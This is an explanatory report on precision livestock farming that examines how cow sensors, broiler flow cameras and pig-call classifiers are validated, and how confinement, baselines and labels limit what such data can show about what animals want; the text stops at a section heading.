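# Inferring what confined farm animals want from sensor and camera data

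## What farm monitoring systems measure, and how confinement enters the data

Precision livestock farming (PLF) is the continuous, automated monitoring and management of farm animals with sensors, cameras, microphones and algorithms. A collar logs how long a cow chews the cud, a microphone in a pig barn picks up coughing, and a camera above a flock of broilers (chickens raised for meat) measures how much the birds move. Software turns the recordings into a number or a warning. The farmer may then treat a cow, or an automatic controller may change the ventilation.

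Most of the equipment on farms exists to raise output and save labour. Researchers and vendors also offer its data as evidence about animal welfare, and some researchers hope to use it for the harder task of inferring what the animals want. But most of the animals in the data live in restricted housing. *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* (Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers have applied precision livestock farming (PLF) mainly to conventional production systems and have paid less attention to systems that place more value on welfare. Conventional systems tend to keep animals in pens, cubicles and closed houses. A cow in a barn with no pasture cannot graze, so recordings of her contain no grazing, and a model fitted to those recordings provides no evidence about whether she would like to.

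### One signal, from sensor to farmer

A tag strapped to a dairy cow's leg contains an accelerometer, a chip that measures movement along three axes. Farmers can't use the raw trace directly, so software computes features from it, such as minutes spent lying, number of lying bouts, and steps. *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies* (Stygar, Gómez and colleagues, 2021) found that several commercial tags measure lying and standing accurately, but measure walking and steps less accurately.

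Developers then build a model that maps the features to a condition, such as lameness. To do this, they need a reference label, the human or experimental judgement that the model has to reproduce. For lameness, this is usually a score given by a person who watches each cow walk. Researchers often call the reference label the gold standard, though it can contain errors. If the scorers miss mild lameness, a model that reproduces their scores will tend to miss it too.

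Developers then report sensitivity (the share of lame cows the system flags) and specificity (the share of sound cows it doesn't flag). Among the 35 locomotion systems in a review by Sani, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), *Application of precision livestock farming*, sensitivity ran from 58% to 97% and specificity from 42% to 99%, so two systems that both "detect lameness" can differ widely in accuracy.

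The model's output then becomes the basis for a welfare claim. For lameness, the step from "this cow is likely lame" to "this cow is doing badly" is short, because a lame cow is probably in pain. Finally, the farmer gets a message and is supposed to check the cow, but often doesn't. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) cites work by Hogeveen and colleagues in which only 21% of disease alerts led farmers to check the animal.

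Sani and colleagues sort systems by how far along this chain they go. A level I system measures something, level II interprets the measurement as a state of the cow, level III combines it with other information such as treatment costs, and level IV recommends or carries out an action. Of 151 dairy systems in papers from 2014 to 2024, 91% were at level II, three reached level III and none reached level IV. The reviewers acknowledge that commercial products may well do more than the published ones. The published research has gone overwhelmingly into inferring state from features, which is also the step that uses the reference labels.

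### What farmers buy

Survey figures on digital livestock tools can make PLF seem more common than it is, because they can include simple record-keeping, such as a herd register on a laptop. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre based *The state of digitalisation in EU agriculture* on answers from 1,444 respondents in nine EU countries. EU Reporter's *New study highlights state of play in digitalization in EU agriculture* (2025) reports that 83% use at least one livestock-specific tool. But according to a blog post on the same survey, *The State of Digitalisation in EU Agriculture*, digital livestock records are the most widely used, at 66%, with cameras, sensors and automation far behind. In the UK and Ireland, 42% of 300 livestock farmers in an online survey said they use smart technology, and dairy farmers were the most likely to use it, according to Farmers Weekly's *Stockmanship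 still vital amid rise in artificial intelligence*.

Farmers who buy sensors use them mostly for reproduction and milk. Heat detection sells best. A cow in heat, or oestrus, is briefly fertile and moves about more, and a farmer who misses this period loses weeks of production. On Italian farms, Abeni and colleagues (2019) found automated heat detection at 48.6%, milk recording at 39.4%, milking robots at 3.4% and monitoring of locomotion problems at 0.2%. Tuyttens and colleagues, who report these figures, add that the early commercial successes in other species were feeding stations for sows and automatic weighing for chickens. Farmers bought these systems to make production more efficient and improve their own quality of life.

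Stygar and colleagues found 129 dairy products on sale in 2020 that had some bearing on welfare, excluding those that only detected heat or calving. These included 37 based on accelerometers, 37 based on weighing, 14 boluses that sit in the cow's stomach and 10 cameras. They found external validation for 18 of the 129 (14%), meaning a test on animals or farms not used to develop the product.

The reviewers asked welfare experts how relevant each trait the products measure was to good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. The experts rated nine traits as very relevant to health and seven to feeding, but only one, grazing time, to appropriate behaviour. For cows kept indoors all year, a validated grazing sensor would record zero every day.

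Schillings and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Potential of Precision Livestock Farming Technologies*, sorted technologies for several species, drawn from 247 papers and from products on the market, by stage of development and by the part of welfare they address. Tools for feeding, air quality and disease were often on sale, but the reviewers judged that these could at best move an animal from a bad state to a neutral one. Tools that follow social contact or maternal behaviour, which might indicate positive states, were mostly at the proof-of-concept or validation stage. *The Impact of Precision Livestock Farming Technologies* (2026) still describes wearable sensors as the mature option and many camera systems as research or prototypes. Buonaiuto, Nannoni and colleagues (2026), in *Precision livestock farming technologies in swine intensive production*, still find that cost, complexity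 and the need for training limit adoption on pig farms.

So very little of what farmers have in their barns measures feelings, and next to nothing measures wants.

### Health, and having what the animal wants

Whether that is a gap depends on what welfare is. Marian Stamp Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist who has worked on animal preferences for decades, says an animal has good welfare if it is in good physical health and has what it wants. Dawkins (2021), in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, argues that this definition condenses the longer official lists of needs and freedoms, and that farmers, scientists and the public could all agree on it.

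She also thinks that computers can apply it. Health is the easy half, since cameras and tags already detect lameness, coughing and fever. For the other half, she proposes that researchers first find out by experiment what the animals want and what they avoid, then watch them in both kinds of situation for differences in sound, posture, movement or hormones. Any sign that reliably distinguishes the two can go into an algorithm that runs on farms where nobody is doing experiments.

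The order matters because many popular measures fail the second step. Cows' eye temperature falls when a handler confines them in a crush to trim their feet, and it also falls when they get very tasty food. Levels of glucocorticoids, the "stress" hormones, rise both in animals that are trying to escape and in animals that have just got a sexual partner. A sensor can track either measure perfectly without showing the farmer whether the animal is pleased.

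Dawkins presents this as a programme that somebody still has to carry out. Dawkins (2025), in *Smart farming and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still lists it as a condition that the public and the industry be satisfied that automated measures capture what people mean by good welfare. (Oxford's page on her research, *Smart farming & artificial intelligence*, mentions a recent grant from the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research and McDonald's, a large buyer of chicken.)

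Not everyone accepts Dawkins's definition. *A Review of Welfare Indicators of Indoor-Housed Dairy Cow* names three main welfare concerns: biological functioning, affective state (how the animal feels) and natural lives. Dawkins's definition can cover the first two, though imperfectly. She uses "what animals want" as a plainer term for what others call positive emotions, but acknowledges that an animal may want something and then not like it.

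A serious rival is the natural-lives view, which holds that an animal should live in something like the environment its kind evolved in and do what its kind does there, and that this matters in itself. Dawkins replies that being chased by a predator is natural too, and no animal wants it. That is a good argument against the idea that everything natural is good, but it does much less to refute the weaker claim that a hen or a pig misses out on something when it never does most of what its kind does, even if it shows no sign of wanting to.

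If natural living matters in itself, an inspector can fault a bare pen by looking at it. Dawkins defines welfare as animals being healthy and having what they want, so under her definition the case against a healthy animal's pen has to come from the animal's behaviour, and only if that behaviour could have revealed the want. Her definition is easier to test and probably easier to agree on, but it is harder to apply to confined animals because confinement can prevent them from showing what they want.

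### How to find out what an animal wants

The standard tool is the preference test, in which an experimenter offers an animal options and records which it takes, or how hard it works for one. Dawkins describes an example of each. Baxter and colleagues (2020) gave broilers ordinary bar perches and flat platforms, and the birds spent considerably more time on the platforms, especially as they grew heavy and had trouble balancing on a bar. McConnachie and colleagues (2018) put a rotating brush behind a heavy gate, and dairy cows pushed hard to reach it. The second result is more convincing because a cow that merely wandered towards the brush out of boredom would presumably give up at the gate.

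Every such result is relative to a choice set, the options open to the animal at the time. In the perch comparison, these were bars and platforms. The broilers' behaviour is evidence that they prefer platforms to bars, but it does not show how either compares with a straw bale or a tree.

Valence is whether a state or situation is positive or negative for the animal. It is unusually easy to judge in chicks, because they give loud, high-pitched calls when cold, hungry or alone, and soft twitters when warm and with the hen. A computer can tell the two kinds of call apart.

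A baseline is the state that a monitoring system treats as normal and measures deviations from. For the cow with the leg tag, it might be her own average lying time over the past few weeks, or her herd's average. Either baseline reflects what is usual in that barn, so a cow's lying time can match it even when her bedding is bad.

An adapted preference is one shaped by the restricted conditions of an animal's life. Suppose a farmer opens a gate to a field, and cows that have always lived indoors stay by the feed trough. They may dislike grass, or the field may be unfamiliar and they will crowd the gate in a month. Critics of preference tests have long objected that animals may not know the options and that their choices change with experience. Dawkins answers that computers help because they can track choices for months, while a human observer might watch for an afternoon. Longer recording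 does help when the problem is novelty that wears off. It doesn't help when an option was never in the pen, and it may not help much with habits or fears formed early in life.

### When a score gets read as a preference

Preference inference means using an animal's behavior to draw conclusions about what it wants. Few products claim to do this. People tend to do it later, when they explain what a product's score means.

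A good tag measures a cow's lying time about right, but inferring comfort or preference from it takes more evidence. Stygar and colleagues note that lameness lengthens lying time and mastitis (an infection of the udder) shortens it, so someone has to rule out both before attributing a cow's twelve hours of lying to a comfortable bed. Even then, finding out which bed she prefers requires giving her a choice of two. Cows on pasture lie longer and with fewer interruptions than cows in cubicles, which at least suggests that lying time in a cubicle is a poor guide to how a cow would rest if she had the choice. When a dashboard shows lying time as a green bar, readers can easily mistake the measurement for evidence that the cow likes her bed.

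Marketing can also skip the question of what animals want. Buller and colleagues quote the maker of a camera system that tracks the distribution and activity of broilers, who sells its output as "valuable indicators of broiler welfare". The output may help reveal lameness or a broken heater. But a farmer, retailer or shopper who thinks of welfare roughly as Dawkins does will take "good welfare" to include the birds having what they want, which nobody has tested. The same thing happens when a week without alerts is reported as a week of contented animals. Buller and colleagues worry that health and productivity will come to define welfare simply because farms have those data. Tuyttens and colleagues recommend that suppliers stop claiming to assess overall welfare and add a disclaimer about what their data cannot cover.

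Location data are the easiest to misread as evidence of preference. Dawkins counts where animals choose to spend their time as an expression of their point of view, and this held when birds could choose between two kinds of perch. In a house with uniform litter, however, a cluster of birds in one corner may reflect a draught or the position of a feeder. The camera output looks much the same in both cases because it does not record what else the birds could have done.

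### Five places where housing enters

Housing can affect a conclusion about an animal at five points. Which animals were recorded, how the data were labeled and what counts as normal for alerts can distort any monitoring product, even a simple lameness alarm. The options the animals could choose from and how they were raised matter when the data are used to infer what the animals want.

1. The animals recorded: developers collect most of their data in conventional housing, where power, wireless coverage and a plain background make sensors cheaper and more accurate, so behaviour that such housing prevents never reaches the training data.
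2. The reference labels: the people who score animals as well or unwell, or who stage "good" and "bad" situations for them, usually do so within the same kind of housing, and the model reproduces their judgement.
3. The norm for alerts: a system that takes the usual state of a herd or flock as its baseline will raise no alert about a problem that all the animals have all the time.
4. The choice set: an animal can take, or work for, only what is within its reach, so its behaviour cannot rank anything else.
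5. The animals' upbringing: an animal that grew up without a perch, a field or loose soil may ignore it, fear it or lack the skill to use it when somebody finally provides one.

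## Cow tags and broiler cameras that raise alerts on deviation

Most dairy monitors follow certain indicators, look for changes and alert the farmer, as Sterrett and Bewley explain in a guide for Kentucky farmers. Measuring change from a baseline works well when a cow suddenly falls ill, but badly when a problem affects the whole barn or builds up slowly.

### A 30% drop

For *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020), researchers fitted 1,171 cows on four commercial dairy farms in Kentucky with leg tags that measured steps and lying time and neck collars that measured eating time. If a cow's steps, lying time or eating time fell at least 30% below her own ten-day moving average, the software added her to a daily list of cows that might be sick or injured.

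In a year the software produced 24,012 alerts, or about 16 per farm per day. The farmers recorded whether they believed each alert and whether they went to look at the cow. They believed 55% of the alerts and doubted 8%, but they checked the cow after only 21%. (This appears to be the source of the 21% that Tuyttens and colleagues credit to Hogeveen.) The share of alerts checked ranged from 2% to 45% across farms. Farmers were more likely to believe an alert and check the cow on days with 20 or fewer alerts, during the working week, and when the cow had calved recently. As the months passed, they became more likely to ignore alerts completely.

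False alarms are part of the explanation. Stachowicz and Umstätter (2021), in *Do we automatically detect health- or general welfare-related issues?*, quote upper values of about 86% sensitivity and 89% specificity for detecting lameness, taken from different studies. In a herd of 200 cows, 10 of them lame, a system that achieved both figures would flag about 9 of the lame cows and 21 of the sound ones, so seven in ten alerts would be false.

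But the Kentucky farmers believed most of their alerts and still didn't check, so false alarms can't be the only reason. The study concludes that alerts have to correspond to something the farmer can act on. A message that a cow ate a third less yesterday may be true and still leave the farmer with no idea what to do.

### Illness, or something wrong

Stachowicz and Umstätter reviewed 100 studies of automated detection, 64 of them aimed at disease. In 57 studies, researchers tried to detect a specific problem from signs that many problems can cause. Different studies used the same two measures, rumination and activity, to detect lameness, mastitis, womb infection, digestive disorders or heat stress, or to predict calving. Each study could report a good result because researchers looked for one condition at a time, but on a farm a cow can be in heat, too hot and slightly lame in the same week.

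Stachowicz and Umstätter conclude that most of the technology can establish only that something is wrong with an animal, even when its developers set out to detect a particular disease. They call this detecting "general welfare-related issues". That term overstates what the sensors detect, because they define welfare as including a positive affective state and natural behaviour, while the sensors register only disturbances. If a cow has never had a field or a brush, the lack of them doesn't register as a disturbance, because her readings have always reflected it.

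Tags also provide little information about what housing prevents animals from doing, because they mostly record feeding, rumination and activity. Stachowicz and Umstätter class these as core behaviours, which animals need in the short term and can perform in nearly any housing, so a product that tracks them can be sold to almost any farm. Grooming, exploration and play are luxury behaviours, which bring longer-term benefits and which animals neglect sooner when something is wrong. Tracking them might therefore give earlier warning, but the reviewers knew of no commercial system that did so. A bare pen also offers little opportunity for these behaviours.

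Housing can also change how animals show illness. Stachowicz and Umstätter cite a finding that free-ranging hens showed a wider variety of sickness behaviour than caged hens. A model trained on caged hens would have fewer signs to learn from.

### How a shared deficit cancels out

One common way to express deviation is the z-score, which measures how far a value lies from the average in units of the usual spread:

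z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is one cow's value for the day, such as the hours she spent lying down. The mean and standard deviation (a measure of how much the cows differ from one another) come from the herd. Suppose the software raises an alert when z is −2 or lower. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | This cow lies for | Mean used | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
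| Good bedding | 9 hours | 11 hours | 1 hour | −2 |
| Worn bedding, every cow loses 2 hours | 7 hours | 9 hours | 1 hour | −2 |
| Worn bedding, but the software keeps the old mean | 7 hours | 11 hours | 1 hour | −4 |

When worn bedding cuts every cow's lying time by two hours, x and the mean both fall by two hours, so neither the difference between them nor the spread changes. The software flags the same cow as before and no others, although the whole herd is now worse off. A proportional loss gives the same result. If every cow loses a fifth of her lying time, the difference and the spread both shrink by a fifth, so z doesn't change.

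Measured against the old mean, this cow drops to −4 and even the average cow drops to −2, which makes the loss obvious. But this comparison requires a record from before the bedding wore out, and no such record exists if the herd has always lain on bad bedding.

Comparing each cow with herself avoids relying on the herd average, but it can miss a gradual change. Suppose a farmer applies the Kentucky rule to a cow that normally lies down for 12 hours a day. If her lying time drops by four hours from one day to the next, it is 33% below her average for the previous ten days, and the farmer gets an alert. If it drops by the same four hours over 100 days, at a little over two minutes a day, it is never more than 3% below her ten-day average, so the farmer gets no alert even though she ends up lying down for only eight hours a day.

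The rolling baseline also absorbs the sudden loss, but later. If the first cow stays at eight hours, the average starts to include those days. By the third day she is less than 29% below it and drops off the list, and after ten days her baseline is eight hours. A longer window would delay this but not prevent it. A fixed baseline would trigger alerts for ordinary changes in behaviour with age, season and stage of lactation.

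Similarly, the software gets worse at finding lame cows as lameness becomes more common in the herd. Suppose that sound cows take about 3,000 steps a day, lame cows take about 2,000, and each group has a standard deviation of 300. If a tenth of the herd is lame, the herd averages 2,900 steps with a standard deviation of about 424, so a typical lame cow has a z of −2.1 and triggers an alert. If half the herd is lame, the average falls to 2,500 and the standard deviation rises to about 583. The same cow, just as lame, now has a z of −0.9 and is less likely to trigger an alert.

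Tuyttens and colleagues warned that developers may train algorithms to treat the average state as good, even when it is bad for the animals. They base this on how such algorithms work and give no example of a commercial product that failed this way. The arithmetic supports their warning for any system whose only baseline is its own animals' data.

They also describe a commercial reason to expect it. Farmers tend to buy tools for problems they consider relevant, unless those problems are intrinsic to the production system or very hard to solve. They would therefore be less likely to buy an alarm for bad stalls, because fixing the stalls would mean rebuilding their barns.

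Tuyttens and colleagues recommend looking for animals that differ from the herd average and for changes within an animal over time, to catch unusual problems that a purpose-built alarm would miss. But neither check can reveal a lasting problem that all the animals share.

### The M&S cameras

Marks & Spencer (M&S), a British retailer, is putting CattleEye's camera monitoring on all 46 farms that supply its milk, according to FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026). Cameras already installed in the dairy parlours film the cows while they are indoors, and algorithms build a health profile of each animal. The algorithms track mobility, body condition, lying time, feeding time and social interactions to produce a "cow comfort score".

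M&S says tests found the algorithm as good as a trained welfare assessor. FarmingUK gives no sensitivity or specificity and doesn't say which of the five measures the tests covered. For mobility or body condition, a trained assessor is a sensible benchmark, since people already score both by eye. For comfort, it is much less clear what would count as a correct assessment. M&S says the cameras will supplement, not replace, regular visits by independent vets.

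The trials did lead to changes in the barns. Farmers altered the bedding of individual cows after looking at lying times, adjusted feeding schedules so that animals spent less time standing, and in some cases changed the stall design. The stall changes are the most interesting because a poor design affects many cows at once, so somebody must have looked at how high or low the measurements were overall, as well as at which cow differed from the rest.

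A network of 46 farms makes that easier. If all the cows on one farm lie for nine hours and cows elsewhere lie for eleven, a comparison between farms will show the difference, even though no cow on the first farm looks unusual in her own herd. The baseline is now the milk pool instead of the herd, so the comparison still misses anything all 46 farms have in common.

### Broiler flocks as moving pixels

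Nobody tags every bird in a house of 20,000 broilers. Dawkins points out in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* that farmers set feed, lighting and drinker height for the average needs of the flock. They also judge welfare by the flock, and her group has spent years working on a camera system for assessing it at that level.

The system, OpticFlock, uses optical flow, which estimates movement from changes in the brightness of an image. *Optical flow, behaviour and broiler chicken welfare in the UK and Switzerland* divided each video frame into 1,200 blocks, estimated the speed of movement in each block every quarter of a second, and reduced the results to four statistics. The mean shows how much the flock moves overall, and the variance shows how much movement differs across the picture. Skew measures how lopsided the distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of it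 lies in the extremes. If most birds sit still while a few walk about normally, skew and kurtosis should both be high. OpticFlock's research page describes kurtosis as a measure of unusual movement within the flock.

The researchers validated these statistics mainly against measures of bodily damage and death: hockburn (a skin lesion on the leg joint), footpad dermatitis (a similar lesion under the foot), gait score (a person's rating of how well the birds walk) and mortality. In an early study of 24 commercial flocks, described in *Technology and Poultry Welfare*, flocks with less movement had more deaths, and flocks with higher skew and kurtosis had more deaths, more hockburn and worse gait. *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare* reports correlations of 0.56 to 0.57 with hockburn, 0.42 to 0.48 with gait score and 0.42 to 0.45 with mortality. Squaring these correlations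 shows that either statistic alone accounts for about a third of the variation in hockburn between flocks and about a fifth of the variation in mortality. According to the review, the literature gives no accuracy figure for the method.

Later work suggested that cameras could give early warning. In 50 flocks, Dawkins, Roberts and colleagues found that skew and kurtosis predicted footpad dermatitis and hockburn at slaughter considerably better than water consumption, bodyweight or mortality did. The UK and Swiss study followed 74 flocks and added up the camera data day by day. The correlation with final mortality became significant by day 1 in the UK flocks and day 4 in the Swiss ones, and the correlation with hockburn by day 3 in the UK and day 2 in Switzerland. That is impressively early, but a farmer would also want to know how many of the flocks the camera picked out went on to do badly,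 and a significant correlation doesn't show that.

A flock statistic could also hide a suffering minority. Gebhardt-Henrich, Stratmann and Dawkins (2021), in *Groups and Individuals*, individually tested 16 birds from each flock, timing how long they took to complete a runway and how long they stood in water before lying down. The flock's flow pattern correlated with the sampled birds' behaviour, and they argue that the variance, skew and kurtosis carry information about the proportion of slow birds as well as the average. This answers the complaint that the cameras measure only averages, but it doesn't help a farmer find individual lame birds.

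*The benefits of smart farming*, by Dawkins, Ellwood and colleagues (2025), reports the most recent trial. According to Faunalytics' *How Smart Camera Technology Can Benefit Chickens And Farmers*, the trial ran from December 2020 to August 2024 on one farm in the European Union and one in the United States. The EU farm had 40 flocks, and the US farm had 48, of which 34 were usable because of incomplete records. The researchers tried to predict each flock's outcomes from its first 15 days, using ordinary farm records, camera data, or both. From day two onwards, using both predicted every outcome better than either source alone on both farms. Data from chicks up to three days old predicted final mortality. McDonald's co-sponsored the grant that paid for the work, and the lead researcher sits on the company's chicken sustainability council.

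Normal mortality also differed between the two farms, averaging 3.99% at 42 days on the EU farm and 9.56% at 52 days on the US farm. Part of the gap is age, since the American birds lived ten days longer. An alert that compared each new flock only with earlier flocks in the same barns would flag a flock heading for 9.5% mortality on the EU farm but not on the US farm.

### Fast-growing birds

Breed shifts the norm in the same way, and comparing farms doesn't help if they all buy the same birds. *Equivalence Between Optical Flow, the Unrest Index, and Walking Distance* notes that leg disorders in broilers are often linked to rapid growth. If every flock in the training data grows fast, heavy birds that walk little and badly will count as normal. The cameras can still pick out the worst of these flocks, but without data from slower-growing flocks, they can't show how much better the ordinary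 ones might walk.

Research within one breed can still be useful. In *Increased activity in broiler chickens is associated with better feed conversion*, Donnelly, Ellwood and colleagues followed 34 commercial flocks of Cobb broilers and found that the more active flocks turned feed into meat more efficiently. The 2025 trial found no link between movement in the first 15 days and feed conversion. Either result should reassure farmers who fear that active birds waste feed. But the Cobb study compared only Cobb flocks, so it can't show how active a different breed would be.

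van Putten, Giersberg and Meijboom (2022), in *Do we improve any aspects of animal welfare by implementing Computer Vision*, make a broader complaint, that the technology takes current farming systems as the default. An algorithm built for commercial broilers might not work on dual-purpose hens, which farmers keep for both eggs and meat and which could be expected to behave more naturally. Models often do worse on animals and farms they were not developed on. Here the failure would count against the birds that behave more naturally, since a farmer who switched to them might lose the use of the cameras.

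### Scoring against a fixed scale

Some measurements don't need a norm, such as the acidity of a cow's rumen, the first chamber of her stomach. Stachowicz and Umstätter give a pH between 5.0 and 5.5 as the critical limit for the mild form of acidosis and a pH below 5.0 for the acute form. These limits don't depend on the other cows' readings, so if the whole herd has acidosis, every cow in it gets a bad reading.

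The same approach is possible for lameness and foot lesions. *Individuality of a group* used cameras to predict how a flock's birds are distributed across gait scores, which is more informative than an average. In *Validation of an automated system for at slaughter assessment*, Mulder, Galliot and colleagues set out to compare a camera on the slaughter line with three human assessors, scoring footpad dermatitis on a four-point scale. If every bird in a flock had sore feet, the flock would score badly on such a scale, but z-scores computed within the flock would show nothing unusual. Even OpticFlock is partly absolute in this sense, because the researchers fitted it to percentages of dead and injured birds. Any farmer would recognize a forecast of 9% mortality as bad, as long as the software shows the percentage and not just the difference from last time.

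So the reply to Tuyttens and colleagues is a good one for conditions that have such a scale, but there are fewer of these than one might hope. Stachowicz and Umstätter point out that non-specific signs such as feeding and activity rarely have a distinct threshold, so developers have to calculate a reference value. These signs are most of what the tags record. For example, there is no number of steps below which a cow is badly off. A fixed scale also covers only what someone has decided to score, so a flock can get a perfect foot score even if it has never had anything to do.

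### What early warning is worth

The other reply is that early detection helps animals now, which is true. *Take the guesswork out of dairy management*, a trade article in Bovine Veterinarian promoting the SenseHub cow monitor, cites studies at Cornell in which flagging cows that deviated from their own normal behaviour detected illness up to three days sooner than traditional methods. For metabolic and digestive disorders, the flags came an average of two days before the farm staff's diagnosis. The article is promotional, but the claim is plausible, because illness changes how a cow behaves and measuring change is the right way to look for it. A cow with a painful gut is better off being treated two days earlier, whether she lives in a cubicle barn or in a field.

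An alert helps a cow only if somebody goes to look at her, and farmers in Kentucky left almost four in five alerts unchecked. The broiler studies tested whether cameras can predict a bad outcome, not whether farmers who get the warning have fewer dead or injured birds.

A farm can have few alerts because its cows have all had the same bad stalls for years, so someone has to report the stalls separately.

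## Pig call classifiers that separate positive from negative sounds

Software that compares each cow with the rest of her herd can miss a problem that affects them all, such as bad stalls. A classifier of pig calls could, in principle, avoid this. Researchers record pigs in situations the researchers consider good or bad for the animals, and a model learns to tell the two sets of recordings apart. On a farm, the model would compare each grunt or squeal with those recordings rather than with calls from the rest of the herd, so every pig in a barn could score badly if they were all in distress.

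Products for pigs have mostly measured things other than feelings. *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* (Gómez, Stygar and colleagues, 2021) found 83 products on the market, five of them based on microphones, and named the lack of technology for assessing feelings as an important gap.

### The recordings

The best-known attempt to separate positive from negative pig calls is by Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter*. They pooled more than 38,000 calls from research groups in Czechia, Switzerland, Norway, Germany and France, and analysed 7,414 of them, from 411 pigs in 19 kinds of situation.

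Nobody measured how the pigs felt. The researchers gave each situation a valence by what they call "intuitive inference". They counted a situation as negative if pigs avoid it and it would reduce their fitness in natural life, such as isolation, fighting or restraint. They counted it as positive if pigs approach or search for it and it would increase their fitness. On this basis, 2,285 calls were positive and 5,129 were negative. Briefer and colleagues list seven positive situations:

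| Situation | What the pigs were doing | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reunion | Rejoining mother and littermates after 3 to 10 minutes alone | 945 |
| Running | Running in pairs between the home pen and a test arena | 705 |
| Enriched arena | Spending 5 or 10 minutes in pairs in a familiar enriched arena | 337 |
| Positive conditioning | Spending 10 minutes alone in an arena they had learned to associate with something good | 119 |
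| After nursing | Approaching the mother's head | 79 |
| Huddling | Lying together with littermates | 74 |
| Before nursing | Approaching the mother's head | 26 |

Most of the negative calls came from isolation (2,069) and physical restraint (1,081). The rest included calls recorded during castration without anaesthetic, in an empty arena and at a French slaughterhouse.

Few people would dispute that castration is negative, but some of the milder labels are debatable. The Norwegian pigs lived in pairs in 2.6-square-metre pens with sawdust on the floor. In the "barren" situation, which counted as negative, they spent ten minutes in an empty concrete arena more than three times that size. They may have disliked this or enjoyed it. When the same pigs ran down the corridor, all their calls counted as positive, including those from runs that ended in the barren arena.

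Eleven of the situations come from an earlier study, *Encoding of Situations in the Vocal Repertoire of Piglets (Sus scrofa)*, whose researchers asked experts to rank the situations from worst to best and did not measure the piglets' emotions either. *Emotional valence*, an abstract that appears to describe the same work, reports 28 experts. Of eight acoustic measures, only call length followed the ranking, with longer calls in worse situations.

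### What 91.5% accuracy means

Briefer and colleagues turned each call into a spectrogram, a picture that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. They adapted ResNet-50, a neural network for classifying images, to sort the spectrograms. In each of ten runs, they trained it on a random 70% of the calls and used the other 30% for validation. They kept the version that did best on the validation calls and reported its accuracy on those same calls. On average across the ten runs, the network identified the valence (positive or negative) correctly for 91.5% of calls and picked the right situation out of 19 for 81.5%.

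Because 69% of the calls were negative, a program that always answered "negative" would be wrong 31% of the time. The network was wrong less than 9% of the time, which is a large improvement.

A simpler statistical method did much worse than the network. It used four measures of each call, including its length and how noisy it was, and got the valence right for 61.7% of calls it had not been fitted to, against 50.5% by chance. For squeals and screams alone, it did not do significantly better than chance. Briefer and colleagues attribute the network's advantage to the extra information in a whole spectrogram. That probably explains part of the gap, but the network also had an easier test. The average pig contributed 18 calls, so a random split puts calls by the same pig, often from the same session, into both training and validation. The network could therefore have classified some calls correctly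 by recognising the pig or session, whereas the simpler method controlled for the pig's identity.

The researchers did check for a related shortcut, in which a network identifies the set a recording came from by its background noise. This would have revealed the valence of calls in three of the seven sets, where every call had the same valence. They therefore trained a separate network on each set. In the four sets that contained both valences, accuracy ranged from 90% to 97%, and they cautiously concluded that background noise had helped very little. This makes it unlikely that differences between teams explain the result, but differences within a site could still contribute. For example, the enriched Norwegian arena had a thick layer of straw, which would have dampened echoes, while the barren one had bare concrete.

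Briefer and colleagues write that a finished system should still undergo external validation. Even a stricter internal test is difficult with the recordings they published. Few of the clips identify the pig, so *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) used file names to work out which calls came from the same animal or group, and kept those calls together on one side of the split between training and test data. Fighting, huddling, running and the approach to the mother before nursing dropped out of the test set because none of their recordings had a usable identity. All but fighting are positive situations, so this fairer test of the network covers even fewer kinds of positive situation. The approach to the mother alone had supplied about a third of the positive calls in the 2022 study.

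### Later classifiers

Some later projects have the more modest aim of identifying the type of sound. In *A Conformer-Based Time–Frequency Decoupling Network for Pig Vocalization Behavior Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort recordings from a commercial farm into five types, including coughs, screams and feeding sounds. A person can check many of these labels, unlike "positive", by listening to the recording or watching the pig.

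Other researchers have focused on emotion. *Hierarchical Acoustic Encoding Distress in Pigs* tested models on pigs not in their training data and found that some causes of distress are easy to confuse because they produce similar signs of arousal (how worked up an animal is). *Machine Learning Algorithms Can Predict Emotional Valence Across Ungulate Vocalizations* (2025) extends the approach to several hoofed species, with a dataset of 3,181 contact calls labelled by situation and valence.

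Nicolaisen, Bollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Framework for Classification of Fattening Pig Vocalizations in a Conventional Farm*, recorded pigs in ordinary commercial housing and used expert knowledge to class 59.7% of the sounds as "positive/neutral" and 37.8% as negative. The positive/neutral category does not separate pleased grunts from indifferent ones, and grunting was by far the most frequent sound, so the 59.7% figure does not show that the pigs were content most of the time.

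### How labels carry the housing

A classifier trained on two labels estimates which set of recordings a new call resembles more. In simplified form:

odds of "positive" = (frequency of such sounds among positive calls ÷ their frequency among negative calls) × (number of positive calls ÷ number of negative calls)

The classifier's score depends on which situations the researchers recorded. In the 2022 data, reunion and running supplied 72% of the positive calls, and isolation and restraint supplied 61% of the negative ones. So a high score means, roughly, that a call sounds more like a piglet returning to its mother than like one shut in a box. Reunion also ended a bad situation the experimenters had created, so much of what the model learns as "positive" may be relief.

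Suppose a pig has lived on concrete all its life and has never rooted, which means searching for food by pushing its snout through soil. When it gets fresh straw, it makes short grunts, which the model scores at 0.95 out of 1. If the pig later roots in a field and its grunts again score 0.95, the scores will not show any preference for the soil, even if the pig would leave the straw for it every time. If the pig makes sounds while rooting that are absent from the recordings, the model will still put them in one of its two classes, and nobody can predict which.

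None of the positive situations was outdoors or on soil. The closest was the Norwegian enriched arena, which had straw, toys, sliced apples and corn flakes on a concrete floor. The best possible score therefore means "as good as those situations", but a farmer who sees it on a phone will probably read it as "good".

Labels can also reflect untested assumptions about housing. The researchers put calls from the barren arena in the negative class because they assumed the arena was bad for the pigs. If a model trained on those calls gives low scores to pigs on bare concrete, the scores aren't independent evidence that bare concrete is bad. The assumption may well be right, but a pork producer who disputed it would have no reason to be persuaded by the model.

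### Dawkins's test for a welfare signal

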